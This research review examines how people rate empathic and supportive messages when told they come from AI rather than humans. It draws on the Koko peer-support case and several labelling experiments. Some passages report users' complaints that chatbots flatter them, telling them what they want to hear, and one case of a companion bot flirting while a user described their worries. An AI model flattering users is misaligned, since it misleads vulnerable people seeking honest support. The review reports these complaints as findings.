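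*Self-Care from Anywhere* describes similarly mixed reactions in a South African focus group of young women who tried an AI companion in an HIV self-care toolkit. One said it felt like talking to a friend, because it had asked how she was feeling and used the local exclamation "Eish". Another said she did not trust it because it was an artificial tool without real feelings, though the code beside her quotes suggests that she also said she had felt comfortable using it. A third wondered what would happen if someone became suicidal after a positive test, and pointed out that a doctor could arrange counselling. More convincing sympathy from the chatbot would not address her concern about who would act in an emergency.

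### Doubts that come with use

Regular users also have complaints that newcomers might not expect. One of Volpato and colleagues' participants was describing their worries to a bot on Character.ai, a service where users talk to invented characters, when it began to flirt. Another described a traumatic childhood experience to an OpenAI chatbot, and the company's content filter flagged the message. The participants also worried about flattery. April said the chatbot "wants to tell you what like you want to hear". One of the employees in the stress exercise complained more mildly, saying that the chatbot gave plenty of validation but that it might have been better if it had challenged them.

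The worry about flattery differs from the objection to mimicked empathy. Someone who dislikes simulated sympathy might want the chatbot to stick to practical questions, while someone worried about flattery may distrust the sympathy because they find it pleasant. Several participants connected this worry to business, reasoning that a company that profits from frequent use has little reason to build a chatbot that tells its customers they are wrong.

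Some users feel uncomfortable because of what other people might think. Leigh had used a chatbot for six months and described picking up the phone almost automatically for an "emotional dump", but still felt "kind of stupid speaking to a robot about your feelings". Leigh put this down to imagining what others would think. Because participants experienced stigma, a user's stated doubts may partly repeat what friends think of the habit. Stigma could also lead satisfied users to keep quiet, which would make skepticism look more widespread than it is.

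A larger survey found that nearly all repeat users thought ChatGPT was at least a little helpful. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, collected ratings and written comments in April 2024 from 270 people in 29 countries who used ChatGPT for emotional or mental health support. They rated it very helpful (37%), helpful (36%) or a little helpful (26%), and only one person said it was not helpful at all. In their comments, people described feeling connected and relieved, but also embarrassed or disappointed. Their criticisms included superficial emotional engagement, limited information and a lack of professionalism.

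These ratings mostly leave out people who try a chatbot once and dislike it, because Luo and colleagues excluded anyone who had used ChatGPT for support only once or twice, and Volpato and colleagues required weekly use. More than a third of Luo and colleagues' respondents lived in South Africa and only 3% in the United States, so their answers are not directly comparable with American polls. Volpato and colleagues also excluded people taking mental health medication. One of their researchers, who occasionally used such chatbots, sorted the answers into themes before discussing them with the others.

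Interviews are better for finding people's reasons than for measuring how common those reasons are. A participant who never mentioned flattery may not have thought of it that day, and a theme that 12 of 24 regular users raised may be rarer or more common among everyone else. But many of these users accepted chatbots without believing that they have feelings, so that belief can't be the only reason people accept them.

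### Koko's recycled replies

Koko, an online peer support service, offers two cases in which people rated replies to their own problems. Users post a short description of something troubling them, and strangers reply with encouragement or a more hopeful way of seeing it. A chatbot passes the messages between them, and recipients then rate each reply as good, ok or bad. Most users are young, with an average age of 18 in a 2017 survey.

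*Towards an Artificially Empathic Conversational Agent for Mental Health Applications* (Morris, Kouddous and colleagues, 2018) examined whether the chatbot could provide support itself. Language models of the time could not write good replies from scratch, so the researchers reused old ones. For each new post, their program searched an archive of about 73,000 earlier posts for a close match, based on shared words and similar meaning. If it found one, it sent the user a reply that somebody had written to the earlier post and the recipient had rated favourably. The chatbot presented this reply as its own idea.

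Over a month in 2016, users rated 79.2% of 3,770 such replies ok or good. They rated the 43,596 peer replies from the same period "good" significantly more often. But we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference came from dislike of machines and how much from poorly matched replies. One boy or man who lacked confidence with a girl received advice addressed to a girl. The program also sometimes selected replies in which the original writer mentioned their own eating disorder, which makes little sense coming from a chatbot.

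In January 2018 the team ran a controlled test with 1,284 new users. Everyone received a reply that a peer had just written for them, but the service told a randomly chosen third that it came from a robot. Of those who believed a peer had written the reply, 60.6% rated it good, compared with 51.6% of those told it came from a robot. The nine-point difference comes from the label, since peers wrote every reply. Given the size of the groups, the true difference could plausibly be between about 3 and 15 points. Participants were rating replies to their own troubles on a service they had chosen to use, which is closer to ordinary life than judging a stranger's exchange.

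The two versions also differed in more than the label. The human version began by simply announcing that someone had replied, while the robot version began, "I'm just a robot and I'm still learning, but here's a thought." Morris and colleagues hoped this modesty would make people more forgiving, but acknowledged that it might have made them more critical. They also couldn't check whether users believed the label.

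Using peers' replies creates another problem. Peers often comfort people by writing things like "I deal with anxiety too", which is absurd coming from a chatbot. Some users may have rated such replies lower because the chatbot label made the text false, rather than because they object to machine support in general. Ratings might drop less for a chatbot that never claimed to have a human past.

Morris and colleagues suspected that the penalty would be hard to remove. They argued that a chatbot's empathy might always seem inauthentic because the chatbot has no lived experience. They also suggested that the effort behind a reply could matter as much as its content, because people value knowing that another person has listened and thought about their situation. Their experiment did not test either explanation.

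### What happened in 2023

Five years later Koko's co-founder Rob Morris, the first author of that paper, seemed to confirm the suspicion. In October 2022 Koko began letting the people who write replies request a draft from GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that predates ChatGPT. They could edit the draft, send it as it was or reject it. On 6 January 2023 Morris announced on Twitter that Koko had used GPT-3 to support about 4,000 people. He said recipients had rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than messages that humans wrote alone, and response times had halved. But Koko had soon withdrawn the feature, because "once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine, it didn't work." He added that simulated empathy "feels weird, empty."

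Most readers took this to mean that Koko had concealed the AI's role and that recipients had liked the messages until Koko revealed the truth. Morris then said this was wrong. According to Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, he explained that the "people" in his tweet were himself and his team. He said Koko's users had known about the bot from the start, because the service explained it when they joined and each assisted message carried a note. He said he had stopped the test because it "felt kind of sterile". He told Vice, in *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023), that over time he noticed which messages the helpers had barely edited, and that this changed the dynamic, "at least to me".

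If that account is right, nobody measured a fall in ratings after a disclosure. Morris reported that recipients rated the assisted messages higher, and they could already see the note when they rated them. This is nearly the opposite of the story that made Koko famous. The supposed loss of appeal was the reaction of a few people who ran the service and had read many of these messages. Morris had also argued in print since 2018 that machine empathy might always seem inauthentic, so his distaste is weak evidence of how a teenager reading one reply would feel.

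The higher ratings are weak evidence too. Helpers decided when to use a draft, and may have done so more often for posts that were easy to answer. Recipients may also have given higher ratings because they were pleased to get a faster reply. According to *A Mental Health Tech Company ran an AI Experiment on Real Users* (2023), Morris said he had no official data to share, so outsiders can't check either possibility. Koko's own statement, *Can harnessing AI help improve well being* (2023), repeated that the drafts improved ratings but gave no figures. In it, Morris compared purely automated support to the fourth "congratulations on your work anniversary" message on LinkedIn.

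It is also unclear how much recipients understood. The note read "written in collaboration with Koko Bot", with no further details. Koko's bot already guided users through every exchange, so a recipient could easily have assumed it had only helped deliver the message, without realising that a language model might have written every word. The ratings therefore can't show that people prefer AI-assisted support when they fully understand what it is.

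Despite the correction, Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Could Help Provide Therapy, but Caution Is Needed* repeated the original version months later, reporting that users could often recognise the bot's replies and disliked them once they knew. It also quoted Morris as saying "we prefer the messiness of human interactions". He may well be right about many people, but Koko's ratings, as he described them, don't show this preference.

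### The dispute over consent

The most damaging accusation was that Koko had experimented on vulnerable people without asking them. Morris partly answered this by clarifying that nobody was chatting directly with GPT-3 while believing it was a person, and that a human helper approved every message. He told Vice that recipients could choose whether to read a reply carrying the note. He also argued that the test would have been exempt from the usual consent requirements if a university had run it, because Koko collected no names, email addresses or other identifying information.

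But a notice on a message falls short of informed consent, which means explaining a study and its risks to people before they agree to take part. Koko did not submit the test to an institutional review board, a committee that checks research on people for ethical problems. John Torous, a psychiatrist who directs digital psychiatry at a Boston hospital, told Gizmodo that such services should "overly disclose" what they are doing because people looking for mental health support are vulnerable. The age of Koko's users makes this more pressing. New Scientist's *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023) reported that, by Koko's own account, most of the more than two million people it had served were adolescents.

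In *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment*, Edwards first reported that American law prohibits research like Koko's without consent unless a review board waives that requirement. He later corrected this because the regulation he cited applies only to federal research projects. Koko told its critics that its clinical advisory board would discuss ethical review for future work.

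Research rules aside, the introduction to Koko's server on Discord, a chat platform, promised users that it "connects you with real people who truly get you". A user who relied on that promise could reasonably object to receiving a barely edited GPT-3 draft, even a good one with a note attached.

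## Experiments that change only the named author

In Koko's 2018 test, replies labeled as coming from a robot received fewer good ratings, but they also opened with a modest remark about still learning. Other researchers have run better-controlled experiments that change only the name attached to the message.

Both groups of readers in these experiments see equally good text, so a lower rating under the AI label can't be due to anything in the writing, such as clumsy phrasing or bad advice. In some experiments, everyone reads the same message. In others, each participant gets a reply to their own story, but the same model writes all the replies from the same instructions, and the differences between them average out over hundreds of people.

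The result may still reflect either a penalty for machines or a bonus for people. Desmond Ong, one of Rubin's co-authors, calls the gap an "AI penalty", according to the Association for Psychological Science. *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, calls it a "human empathy premium". The institute hosts the laboratory of another of Rubin's co-authors. An experiment with only two labels can't show which description is right. Adding a group that sees no label would help a little, though its members would start guessing who the author was.

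The same words can mean something different to readers when the named author changes. Readers who think a program wrote "I'm so sorry you're going through this" may take it as untrue, or as a stock phrase like "your call is important to us."

### Real problems under true and false labels

Yin, Jia and Wakslak asked about 500 people, mostly in the United States, to record themselves describing a complicated situation they were in. One had just lost a job, and another couldn't decide whether to repair a truck or replace it. Other people recruited online read some of the transcripts and wrote replies meant to make the speaker feel understood. Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot, wrote the other replies, at about the length of a typical human reply. The speakers then came back to read their replies, and 456 people completed this last stage. The researchers told each speaker that the reply was from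 either another participant or Bing Chat, regardless of who had written it. A Korean course page, *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, describes the procedure and reruns the statistics on the team's public data.

Bing Chat's replies were formulaic. Many began by remarking how difficult or stressful the situation sounded, then named the person's likely feelings and ended by hoping that things would improve, and a few added an emoji. Participants still rated them higher than the human replies on a seven-point measure of feeling heard, which combined six ratings such as feeling understood, validated and cared for. Bing Chat's replies averaged 5.74 and the human replies 5.17. But replies averaged only 5.13 when labelled as Bing Chat's, compared with 5.81 when labelled as human. The table shows both effects on all four main measures.

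| Measure (seven-point scale) | Gain when Bing Chat really wrote the reply | Loss when the label named Bing Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling heard | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| The reply was accurate | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| The author understood me | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Connection to the author | 0.64 | 0.93 |

The label affected ratings of accuracy least and ratings of connection most. Participants could check accuracy by comparing the reply with what they had said, whereas connection depends on having somebody to connect with. So they don't seem to have simply marked everything down once they saw a chatbot named as the author.

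The Bing Chat label also reduced feeling heard by about as much for human-written replies (d = 0.51) as for Bing Chat's (d = 0.52). This helps address a problem in the Koko test, where replies that mentioned the writer's own troubles made no sense coming from a robot. The human writers in this experiment also mentioned their own experiences more often than Bing Chat did. If such mismatches caused most of the penalty, the label should have hurt the human-written replies more, and it did not.

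When both labels were true, the human replies scored only slightly higher (d = 0.08). The margin of error runs from a human lead of 0.34 to an AI lead of 0.20, so either could have a modest advantage that the experiment was too small to detect. In a news release from USC (2024), the researchers' university, Yin said, "It's useful, but they don't like it," and Wakslak explained that the two effects were similar in size and "essentially cancel each other out".

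That balance depends on who the humans are. These were untrained strangers replying to a transcript, and a close friend who already knew about the truck might have done better than either the strangers or Bing Chat. The strangers tended to offer solutions. In a follow-up study, outside raters judged that Bing Chat gave more emotional support than the human writers (5.76 against 4.64) and less practical advice (3.28 against 4.31). Bing Chat also estimated the speakers' reported sadness somewhat more accurately, missing by an average of 1.2 points on a seven-point scale compared with 1.6 for the humans, but it was no better at estimating anger.

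### A larger gap between the texts

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, used the same kind of two-by-two design and found no such balance. Ruben's team, which is separate from Rubin's, took 65 medical questions from a Reddit forum, each with one answer from a doctor and one from ChatGPT. Each participant read one question and one answer, imagined being the patient, and rated the answer's empathy from 1 to 5.

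| Real author | Participants told that a physician wrote it | Participants told that a chatbot wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2.58 | 2.33 |
| ChatGPT | 3.65 | 3.30 |

The chatbot label again lowered ratings, by about a third of a point for ChatGPT's answers and a quarter for the doctors'. But ChatGPT's answers rated about a point higher than the doctors' under the same label, and they still rated well above them when both were labeled correctly. The doctors were answering strangers on the internet, and assistants who didn't know who had written each answer found the doctors' far more hurried. The gap might have been much smaller if the doctors had been writing to their own patients.

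The exclusions in this experiment make the size of its label effect uncertain. Ruben and colleagues recruited 2,484 people but analysed only the 1,454 who passed an attention check, summarised the question accurately and correctly recalled the named author. That left 978 people under the physician label and 476 under the chatbot label. If the groups started out about equal, roughly six in ten people were excluded from the chatbot-label groups, compared with two in ten from the others. Those who remained in the chatbot-label groups may have noticed the word "chatbot" because it mattered to them, which would exaggerate the penalty.

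Still, both experiments found a gain from AI writing and a loss from the AI label. A 2026 review, *AI-Generated Empathy*, calls these "two dueling effects" and reports growing evidence for both. Three of its four authors also worked on Rubin's paper, so the review is not an independent assessment of that work.

### Replies that claim to care lose the most

In all nine studies by Rubin and colleagues, an AI wrote every reply, and only the named author varied.

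In the first study, 725 participants were told they had been paired with either an AI or another participant, then described a recent emotional experience. They waited 60 seconds while their partner supposedly wrote a reply. Both groups then read a reply from OpenAI's GPT-4, which the researchers had instructed to express understanding, shared feeling and care. Participants who thought a person had written the reply rated it as more empathic (d = 0.34). The difference was a little larger (d = 0.43) for a measure of shared warmth, energy and trust between reader and author.

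Across the studies, participants rated the reply differently when told a human wrote it, and they also reported slightly more positive and fewer negative emotions after reading it. This suggests that they weren't just rating chatbot replies as unempathic on principle while feeling equally comforted by them. However, participants reported these emotions minutes after reading a single reply, so the results don't show whether anyone felt different the next day.

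The third study came closer to showing what a reply loses when it is labeled as AI. The researchers had the model write replies that stressed understanding, shared feeling, or care and the wish to help. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, replies stressing understanding got almost the same ratings under either label, while the other two kinds seemed more empathic when participants thought a human had sent them. This fits the earlier point that readers can check a text for understanding but not for feeling or care.

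The penalty in Yin and colleagues' experiment followed a similar pattern. The AI label barely changed how accurate readers found the responses, but it greatly reduced their sense of connection. Neither result shows that readers believe AI truly understands them. They may simply have thought the summary of their situation was correct, regardless of who or what wrote it.

Rubin and colleagues found the label effect with short and long replies, different delays, repeated exchanges and several language models. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, an independent project by Zhao (2025) for a Stanford course, repeated the first study with a newer Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Among the 272 participants analyzed, the human label again raised empathy ratings (d = 0.47). The sample was too small to show that the effect had grown since the original study, but better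 models evidently hadn't removed it.

Zhao also asked participants to rate the three kinds of empathy separately. The label clearly affected ratings of shared feeling and care, but its effect on ratings of understanding was smaller and could have been chance. The original first study did not find this pattern, although a later one in the series did. The third study is the best evidence for it because the replies differed in which kind of empathy they stressed, so participants didn't have to separate all three within one message.

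Readers mostly liked the replies in both versions. Zhao's two groups each rated the reply's empathy above 8 out of 10 on average, so even the people who knew that an AI had written it found it quite empathic.

### When AI only helped

Many people now use AI to write their messages, and a label that names a single author doesn't cover these. Rubin and colleagues found, as mentioned earlier, that readers saw less empathy in a supposedly human reply the more they suspected AI had edited it, even though the researchers had given no hint of this. Suspicion also made the reply seem less supportive. *The Value of Perceiving a Human Response*, an earlier version of their paper with five studies and 3,471 participants, reports that belief in any AI involvement also reduced positive emotions.

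The suspicion may not have caused the low ratings. The researchers did not assign suspicion at random, and someone might have suspected that AI helped write a reply because the reply felt hollow. Zhao looked for the same pattern with far fewer participants and found a weak trend that could easily have been chance, and wondered whether people have started to mind less when others use AI to help them write.

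Suspicion probably also makes the measured label effect too small, because participants who doubt that a human wrote the message react partly as if they had been told an AI wrote it. Checks at the end of an experiment usually test whether participants remember the label, so they can miss people who remember it but never believed it.

In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Moritz Reis, Florian Reis and Wilfried Kunde ran two experiments with 2,280 people in total. The first sample included about 60 nationalities, and the second matched the British population in age, gender and ethnicity. Participants read four short exchanges in which a patient asked for advice on giving up smoking, a colonoscopy, acid reflux or agoraphobia, the fear of being in places that are hard to leave. Everyone read the same text, but the researchers randomly assigned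 participants to be told that the answers came from a doctor, an AI chatbot, or a doctor and an AI working together.

Crediting the advice to a doctor and an AI together lowered ratings almost exactly as much as crediting it to the AI alone. Compared with naming only the doctor, the joint label lowered empathy ratings by d = 0.26 and reliability ratings by d = 0.29. The second experiment showed the same pattern. People in it were also less willing to follow the advice if they thought AI was involved, with or without a doctor's revision.

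Joint authorship was the accurate description, since ChatGPT had drafted all the answers and a physician had edited them, added information and checked them for accuracy. People who were told this thought less of the advice than people who were told that a doctor had written it alone. A clinic that tells patients its messages are AI drafts checked by a doctor may face the same reaction, even if the check is thorough.

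A lack of qualifications might explain the drop in reliability under the chatbot label, since a chatbot has no medical degree and participants would presumably also have trusted the advice less if the label had named a plumber. It explains the drop under joint authorship less well, because a licensed doctor had approved the text. Perhaps participants doubted that the doctor had read it carefully. The label's wording may also matter. Reis and colleagues cite an experiment by Aoki (2021) in which people trusted a combination of humans and AI more after being assured that humans would make the final decision.

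According to Rob Morris, Koko's jointly written messages had the opposite result. But better or quicker replies could have outweighed any negative effect of the note, just as Bing Chat's writing made up for its label.

### How large the effect is

The gap in empathy ratings between the doctor and chatbot labels, a d of 0.27, is easier to picture as a contest. Pick one person at random from the group that saw the doctor label and one from the group that saw the chatbot label, and compare their ratings. If the label had no effect, each would give the higher rating half the time. To find the chance that the doctor-label rating is higher, divide d by the square root of 2, because the difference between two people's ratings varies more than a single person's rating does:

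0.27 ÷ 1.41 = 0.19

In a bell curve, about 58% of cases lie below a point 0.19 standard deviations above the average. So the doctor-label rating is higher about 58 times in 100, ignoring ties, which are common on a seven-point scale. The 61% given earlier for the same d differs because it compared individual readers with the other group's average. Given the margin of error around 0.27, the true chance is probably between 53% and 62%.

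The same sum makes it possible to compare the main experiments.

| Experiment | What people rated | d | Chance that the human-label rating is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reis and colleagues, first experiment | Empathy of advice to somebody else | 0.27 | 58% |
| Rubin and colleagues, first study | Empathy of a reply to their own experience | 0.34 | 59% |
| Zhao | Empathy of a reply to their own experience | 0.47 | 63% |
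| Yin and colleagues | Feeling heard by a reply to their own situation | 0.49 | 64% |

Someone who saw only two readers' ratings and had to guess which reader had seen the human label would do only slightly better than chance. The penalty for the AI label may be larger when people read about their own problems than when they imagine being someone else, perhaps because they care more about who is listening. But the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure, including the rating scale and whether the human was a doctor or a stranger.

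An average effect can also hide differences between people. If ratings fall by half a point on average, every reader may have taken off half a point, or a quarter of them may have taken off two points and the rest none. A d of 0.3 is compatible with both, but they call for different responses from anyone who runs a support chatbot.

### People who think well of AI

There is some evidence that the AI label has a smaller effect on people who think better of the chatbot. Yin and colleagues asked participants to rate their opinion of Bing Chat from −3 to 3. The analysis in *실험 & 통계 분석 실습* implies that the label reduced feeling heard by about 0.90 points for someone with a neutral opinion, and that this reduction shrank by 0.41 points for every step up the scale. It would be less than a tenth of a point for someone who rated Bing Chat at 2 and 1.3 points for someone who rated it at −1.

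Reis and colleagues similarly found that, among participants who saw the chatbot label, those who expected AI to have a larger impact on healthcare, and to bring more opportunities than risks, rated the advice higher on every scale. If skepticism causes the penalty, the penalty may fade as people get used to AI. Wakslak raised this possibility in the USC release but said it "remains to be seen".

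The timing of the questions is a problem for this conclusion. Reis and colleagues asked about attitudes to AI after participants had read and rated the advice, and the order of the columns in Yin and colleagues' data suggests that they did the same. Reading a comforting message gives people a new reason to think well of Bing Chat if they believe Bing Chat wrote it, but not if they believe a stranger did. Opinions of Bing Chat would then track ratings closely under the AI label and only loosely under the human label, as they do in the data. Prior beliefs may well matter too, but these data can't establish that.

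### Does the label change what people do?

Lower ratings didn't make people measurably less curious about the chatbot. At the end of their second experiment, Reis and colleagues offered participants a link to the service that had supposedly produced the answers. The share who saved it was 19.3% under the doctor label, 18.5% under the chatbot label and 22.9% under joint authorship, differences small enough to be chance. With 410 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a real difference of about five points. Participants who rated the advice highly were more likely to save the link, so saving it did reflect some interest. But people can save a link to try a new tool without trusting its medical advice, and willingness to follow the advice did fall, as noted earlier.

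The label can also change how people behave during a conversation. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had university students spend 15 minutes exchanging answers to increasingly personal questions, a standard method for making strangers feel close. Real students had written some of the partner's answers in advance, and a Google language model playing fictional students had written the others. This kept the text constant over a whole exchange, which would be impossible with a live partner.

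When the students thought they were talking to a person, the AI's answers made them feel closer to their partner than the real students' answers did, apparently because the AI revealed more about itself. The AI label reduced this closeness without eliminating it. It also led the students to write shorter answers, which Kleinert and colleagues take as a sign of lower motivation. In a live conversation, shorter messages would give a chatbot less to respond to, so a user's doubts could make its replies worse, an effect that an experiment with fixed text can't detect.

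The AI's answers described the life of a 25-year-old student who did not exist. Some of the lost closeness may have arisen specifically because these details were a personal disclosure under the human label but fiction under the AI label. The participants were also all students under 36, and the researchers excluded anyone with mental health difficulties or in therapy, so the study did not test people who particularly needed support.

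### Waiting for a person

Rubin and colleagues also let participants choose between an immediate reply from an AI and a later one from a human, with waits of various lengths. Many chose to wait for the human. They expected a person to understand them better, share their feelings, care more and leave them less lonely, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute. Those who chose the AI mostly wanted a quick answer or were curious about the AI.

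One reason people waited was that they expected a human to understand them better, but in the third study, replies that stressed understanding were rated about equally well under both labels. People may have meant something deeper than a correct summary, such as understanding that comes from having lived through something similar. Or they may expect a difference that they don't notice when they read a reply.

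In another study, participants could get an immediate AI reply or wait for a human who would read about their experience but never answer. Some chose to wait. Because the human would not reply, these participants can't have been hoping for a better-written response. They wanted a person to know what had happened to them, which a chatbot can't offer however well it writes.

It is harder to say how many people feel this way, and how strongly. *The Value of Perceiving a Human Response* reports that the length of the wait made no difference to people's choices, and that some were willing to wait up to two years. A reply that late would be of little use to someone upset about last week's argument, and people who weighed the delay should be less willing to wait two years than a short time. Their answers therefore probably reflect a principle more than what they would actually do. The participants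 were also in an online study, and their problems were presumably not urgent.

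## Why some experiments find little or no penalty for AI

Several researchers have found that people rate supportive messages highly even when they know AI wrote them, and a few have found that the AI label hardly matters. High ratings don't show that the label has little effect, because readers can mark a reply down for being AI and still prefer it to a human's if it is better written.

### Crisis-line volunteers against GPT-4

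*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments in which 556 people judged replies to somebody else's good or bad news. After each story, participants saw one reply from GPT-4 and one from a person, rated the compassion of both on a five-point scale, and chose the better one. In the first two experiments, the human replies came from five ordinary people whom assistants had picked out of ten as the most compassionate writers. In the last two, they came from volunteers trained to answer calls at a Toronto crisis line.

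In the second and third experiments, about half the participants saw no authors' names and the rest saw the true ones.

| Human writers | AI's lead in compassion, no labels | AI's lead, true labels | Chose the AI reply, no labels | Chose the AI reply, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people picked for compassion | 0.65 | 0.27 | 68% | 57% |
| Crisis-line volunteers | 0.83 | 0.38 | 74% | 62% |

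The AI replies were still rated higher when readers knew who had written them, but their lead was less than half as large. The difference between the two leads is the label effect, which was 0.38 points in one experiment and 0.45 in the other. Ruben and colleagues found a smaller loss, between a quarter and about a third of a point, on a scale of the same length. Readers in the crisis-line experiment therefore penalised the AI at least as much as readers elsewhere did, but they still preferred its replies because the lead from the writing was larger than the penalty.

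### A label that many readers missed

*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) came closer to finding no label effect. The study used 100 texts giving advice to a friend whose relationship might be ending because of cheating or a move abroad. People had written 50 of them and GPT-4 the other 50, both under instructions to sound human. The researchers had chosen these from a larger collection as the 50 of each kind that earlier readers found most human. Each participant read five texts at random, all under the same label, and rated their overall quality and the three kinds of empathy on five-point scales.

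In the first experiment, with 641 people in the final sample, GPT-4's texts scored higher than the human ones for quality (d = 0.41), cognitive empathy (0.50) and motivational empathy (0.34), whatever the label. Emotional empathy did not clearly differ between the two. The label had no statistically significant effect, but the researchers used a stricter threshold than usual, counting a difference only if chance alone would produce one that large less than 1% of the time. On all four measures, both kinds of text still averaged lower under the AI label than under the human label. For example, the average quality score for GPT-4's texts dropped from 4.13 to 3.91.

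Many participants may not have noticed the label. Of the 931 people who took part, 288 (31%) could not correctly recall their instructions afterwards, and the researchers excluded them. But the recall question was multiple choice, so some of those who passed had probably guessed.

Festor and colleagues therefore made the label harder to miss. In a second experiment with 500 people, every page repeated it next to a small picture of a person or a robot. Recall failures fell to 17%. The AI label lowered ratings of quality by 0.31 points (d = 0.26) and of emotional empathy by 0.33 points (d = 0.21), roughly double the differences in the first experiment. Its effects on the other two kinds of empathy were not significant at the study's 1% threshold but would have been at the more common 5% threshold. GPT-4's texts again scored higher than the human-written ones on everything except emotional empathy,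 where there was no clear difference.

Festor and colleagues conclude that they found the usual bias against AI only partially. Their second experiment fits this conclusion poorly, because its label effect on quality is almost identical to the one Reis and colleagues found for the empathy of medical advice (0.27). Together, the two experiments suggest that an inconspicuous label has a small effect, but participants were not randomly assigned to one experiment or the other, so the experiments may also have differed in other ways.

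A label that people notice can also have no effect because they already know the information it contains. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a basic notice that participants were dealing with AI changed none of their perceptions of the system (every d was below 0.08). All participants were rating an AI system, whether or not they saw the notice, so most of them presumably knew already. A notice that the AI was sycophantic, meaning it tended to flatter and agree, did slightly lower their trust in its morals (d = 0.18).

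### Advice that keeps its value when its author loses credit

*People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice* (Böhm, Jörling and colleagues, 2023) found a penalty for AI as the author but not for the text it wrote. In two of the paper's experiments, 1,301 Americans read ChatGPT's advice on a personal goal such as saving money, exercising more or giving up smoking. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from a "knowledgeable artificial intelligence bot" and told the others nothing about the author.

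In the experiment where people chose the goal that mattered most to them, the label lowered ratings of the author's competence from 5.67 to 5.24 on a seven-point scale (a d of about 0.4). Ratings of the advice itself did not detectably change. Because an experiment can be too small to detect a difference, the researchers also tested whether they could rule out a small effect of the label (a d of about 0.2). They could rule it out for ratings of the advice, but not for people's willingness to follow it.

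According to one sentence in the paper's methods, people in the labelled groups rated the content without knowing who had written it, which would make the result meaningless. The sentence is probably a misprint and should refer to the unlabelled groups, because the questions about author and content came in random order.

Another of their experiments, with 1,003 people, bears on whether the gap between labels is a penalty for machines or a bonus for people. It used answers about problems such as global warming and pandemics, some from interviews with human experts and some from ChatGPT. Compared with naming no author, naming the AI lowered its rated competence by 0.40 points, while naming a human expert raised the expert's rating by only 0.15, which could be chance. This looks like a penalty for machines, though readers who saw no name leaned towards thinking that a human had written the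 answer, so telling them so could not have raised their ratings much. Festor and colleagues' unlabelled texts also scored close to those with a human label, perhaps for the same reason.

In *Me vs. the machine?* (Osborne and Bailey, 2025), people did rate dating advice lower when they were told it came from ChatGPT. The advice was for an imaginary friend who found it hard to be authentic on dates. When 168 people compared unlabeled advice from ChatGPT and an online worker, they rated ChatGPT's higher on average for both quality (6.02 against 4.98 out of 7) and authenticity. The researchers then showed ChatGPT's advice to 527 other people, telling some that ChatGPT had written it and others that another online worker had. Those told it was ChatGPT's found it less authentic (d = 0.59), less effective (0.45) and of lower quality (0.30), and were less inclined to recommend it (0.33). Everyone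 read the same four sentences, which began with the word "Authenticity" and so may have drawn attention to the quality that a chatbot most obviously lacks.

It isn't clear why the label hurt advice about dating but not advice about saving money. Osborne and Bailey's survey of 283 people suggests the topic matters. On a scale where 50 meant no preference and 100 a strong preference for a human adviser, the average was 81 for relationships, 65 for health and wellness, and 63 for finance. Only technology fell below 50. The wording of the labels may matter too, since Böhm and colleagues called their AI knowledgeable, while Osborne and Bailey just named ChatGPT.

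### How much the results vary

The table compares these experiments with three that the previous section described.

| Experiment | Whose problem | Kind of text | What each reader saw | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Reader's own | Comfort | One reply | Feeling heard fell (d = 0.49) |
| Rubin and colleagues, first study | Reader's own | Comfort | One reply | Empathy fell (0.34) |
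| Reis and colleagues, first experiment | Someone else's | Medical advice | Four exchanges, one label | Empathy fell (0.27) |
| Ovsyannikova and colleagues, second and third experiments | Someone else's | Comfort | AI and human replies side by side | AI's lead more than halved |
| Festor and colleagues, second experiment | Someone else's | Relationship advice | Five texts, one label | Quality fell (0.26), emotional empathy fell (0.21) |
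| Osborne and Bailey, labelled experiment | Someone else's | Dating advice | One text | Authenticity fell (0.59), quality fell (0.30) |
| Böhm and colleagues, self-chosen goals | Reader's own | Self-improvement advice | One text | Author's competence fell (about 0.4), content unchanged |

Variation on this scale is normal in research on attitudes to AI. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), a meta-analysis of experiments on how consumers respond to AI, pooled 440 results from 76,142 people. The average effect was a small aversion to AI (d = 0.21), but the underlying effects differed so much that, if they follow a bell curve, about a third would favour AI. The pooled experiments mostly concerned business, finance, entertainment and health care, so the average may not apply to comforting messages.

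*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) pooled 146 studies in which people dealt with either a human or a machine that performed equally well, so a difference in ratings is fairly close to the effect of the label alone. Participants found the machines less competent and less likeable, but on average they rated the relationship itself, including rapport and empathy, about the same. The competence result agrees with Böhm and colleagues, while the empathy result disagrees with Rubin and colleagues. However, the machines included robots and virtual characters as well as chatbots, and the results for many of these ratings varied widely.

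*A Meta-Analysis comparing perceptions of human-written and AI-generated empathic responses* comes closest to addressing this question. It separates the effect of who actually wrote a response from the effect of whether it is labeled as human or AI. It accompanies the review *AI-Generated Empathy*, which reported growing evidence for both effects.

### Whose problem it is, and what kind of help they want

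Outside raters are the most common judges in the 23 studies that *AI-Generated Empathy* covers, according to APS Observer's *Teaching*. That would be a serious limitation of this research if the label matters less to outside raters than to people with a problem of their own.

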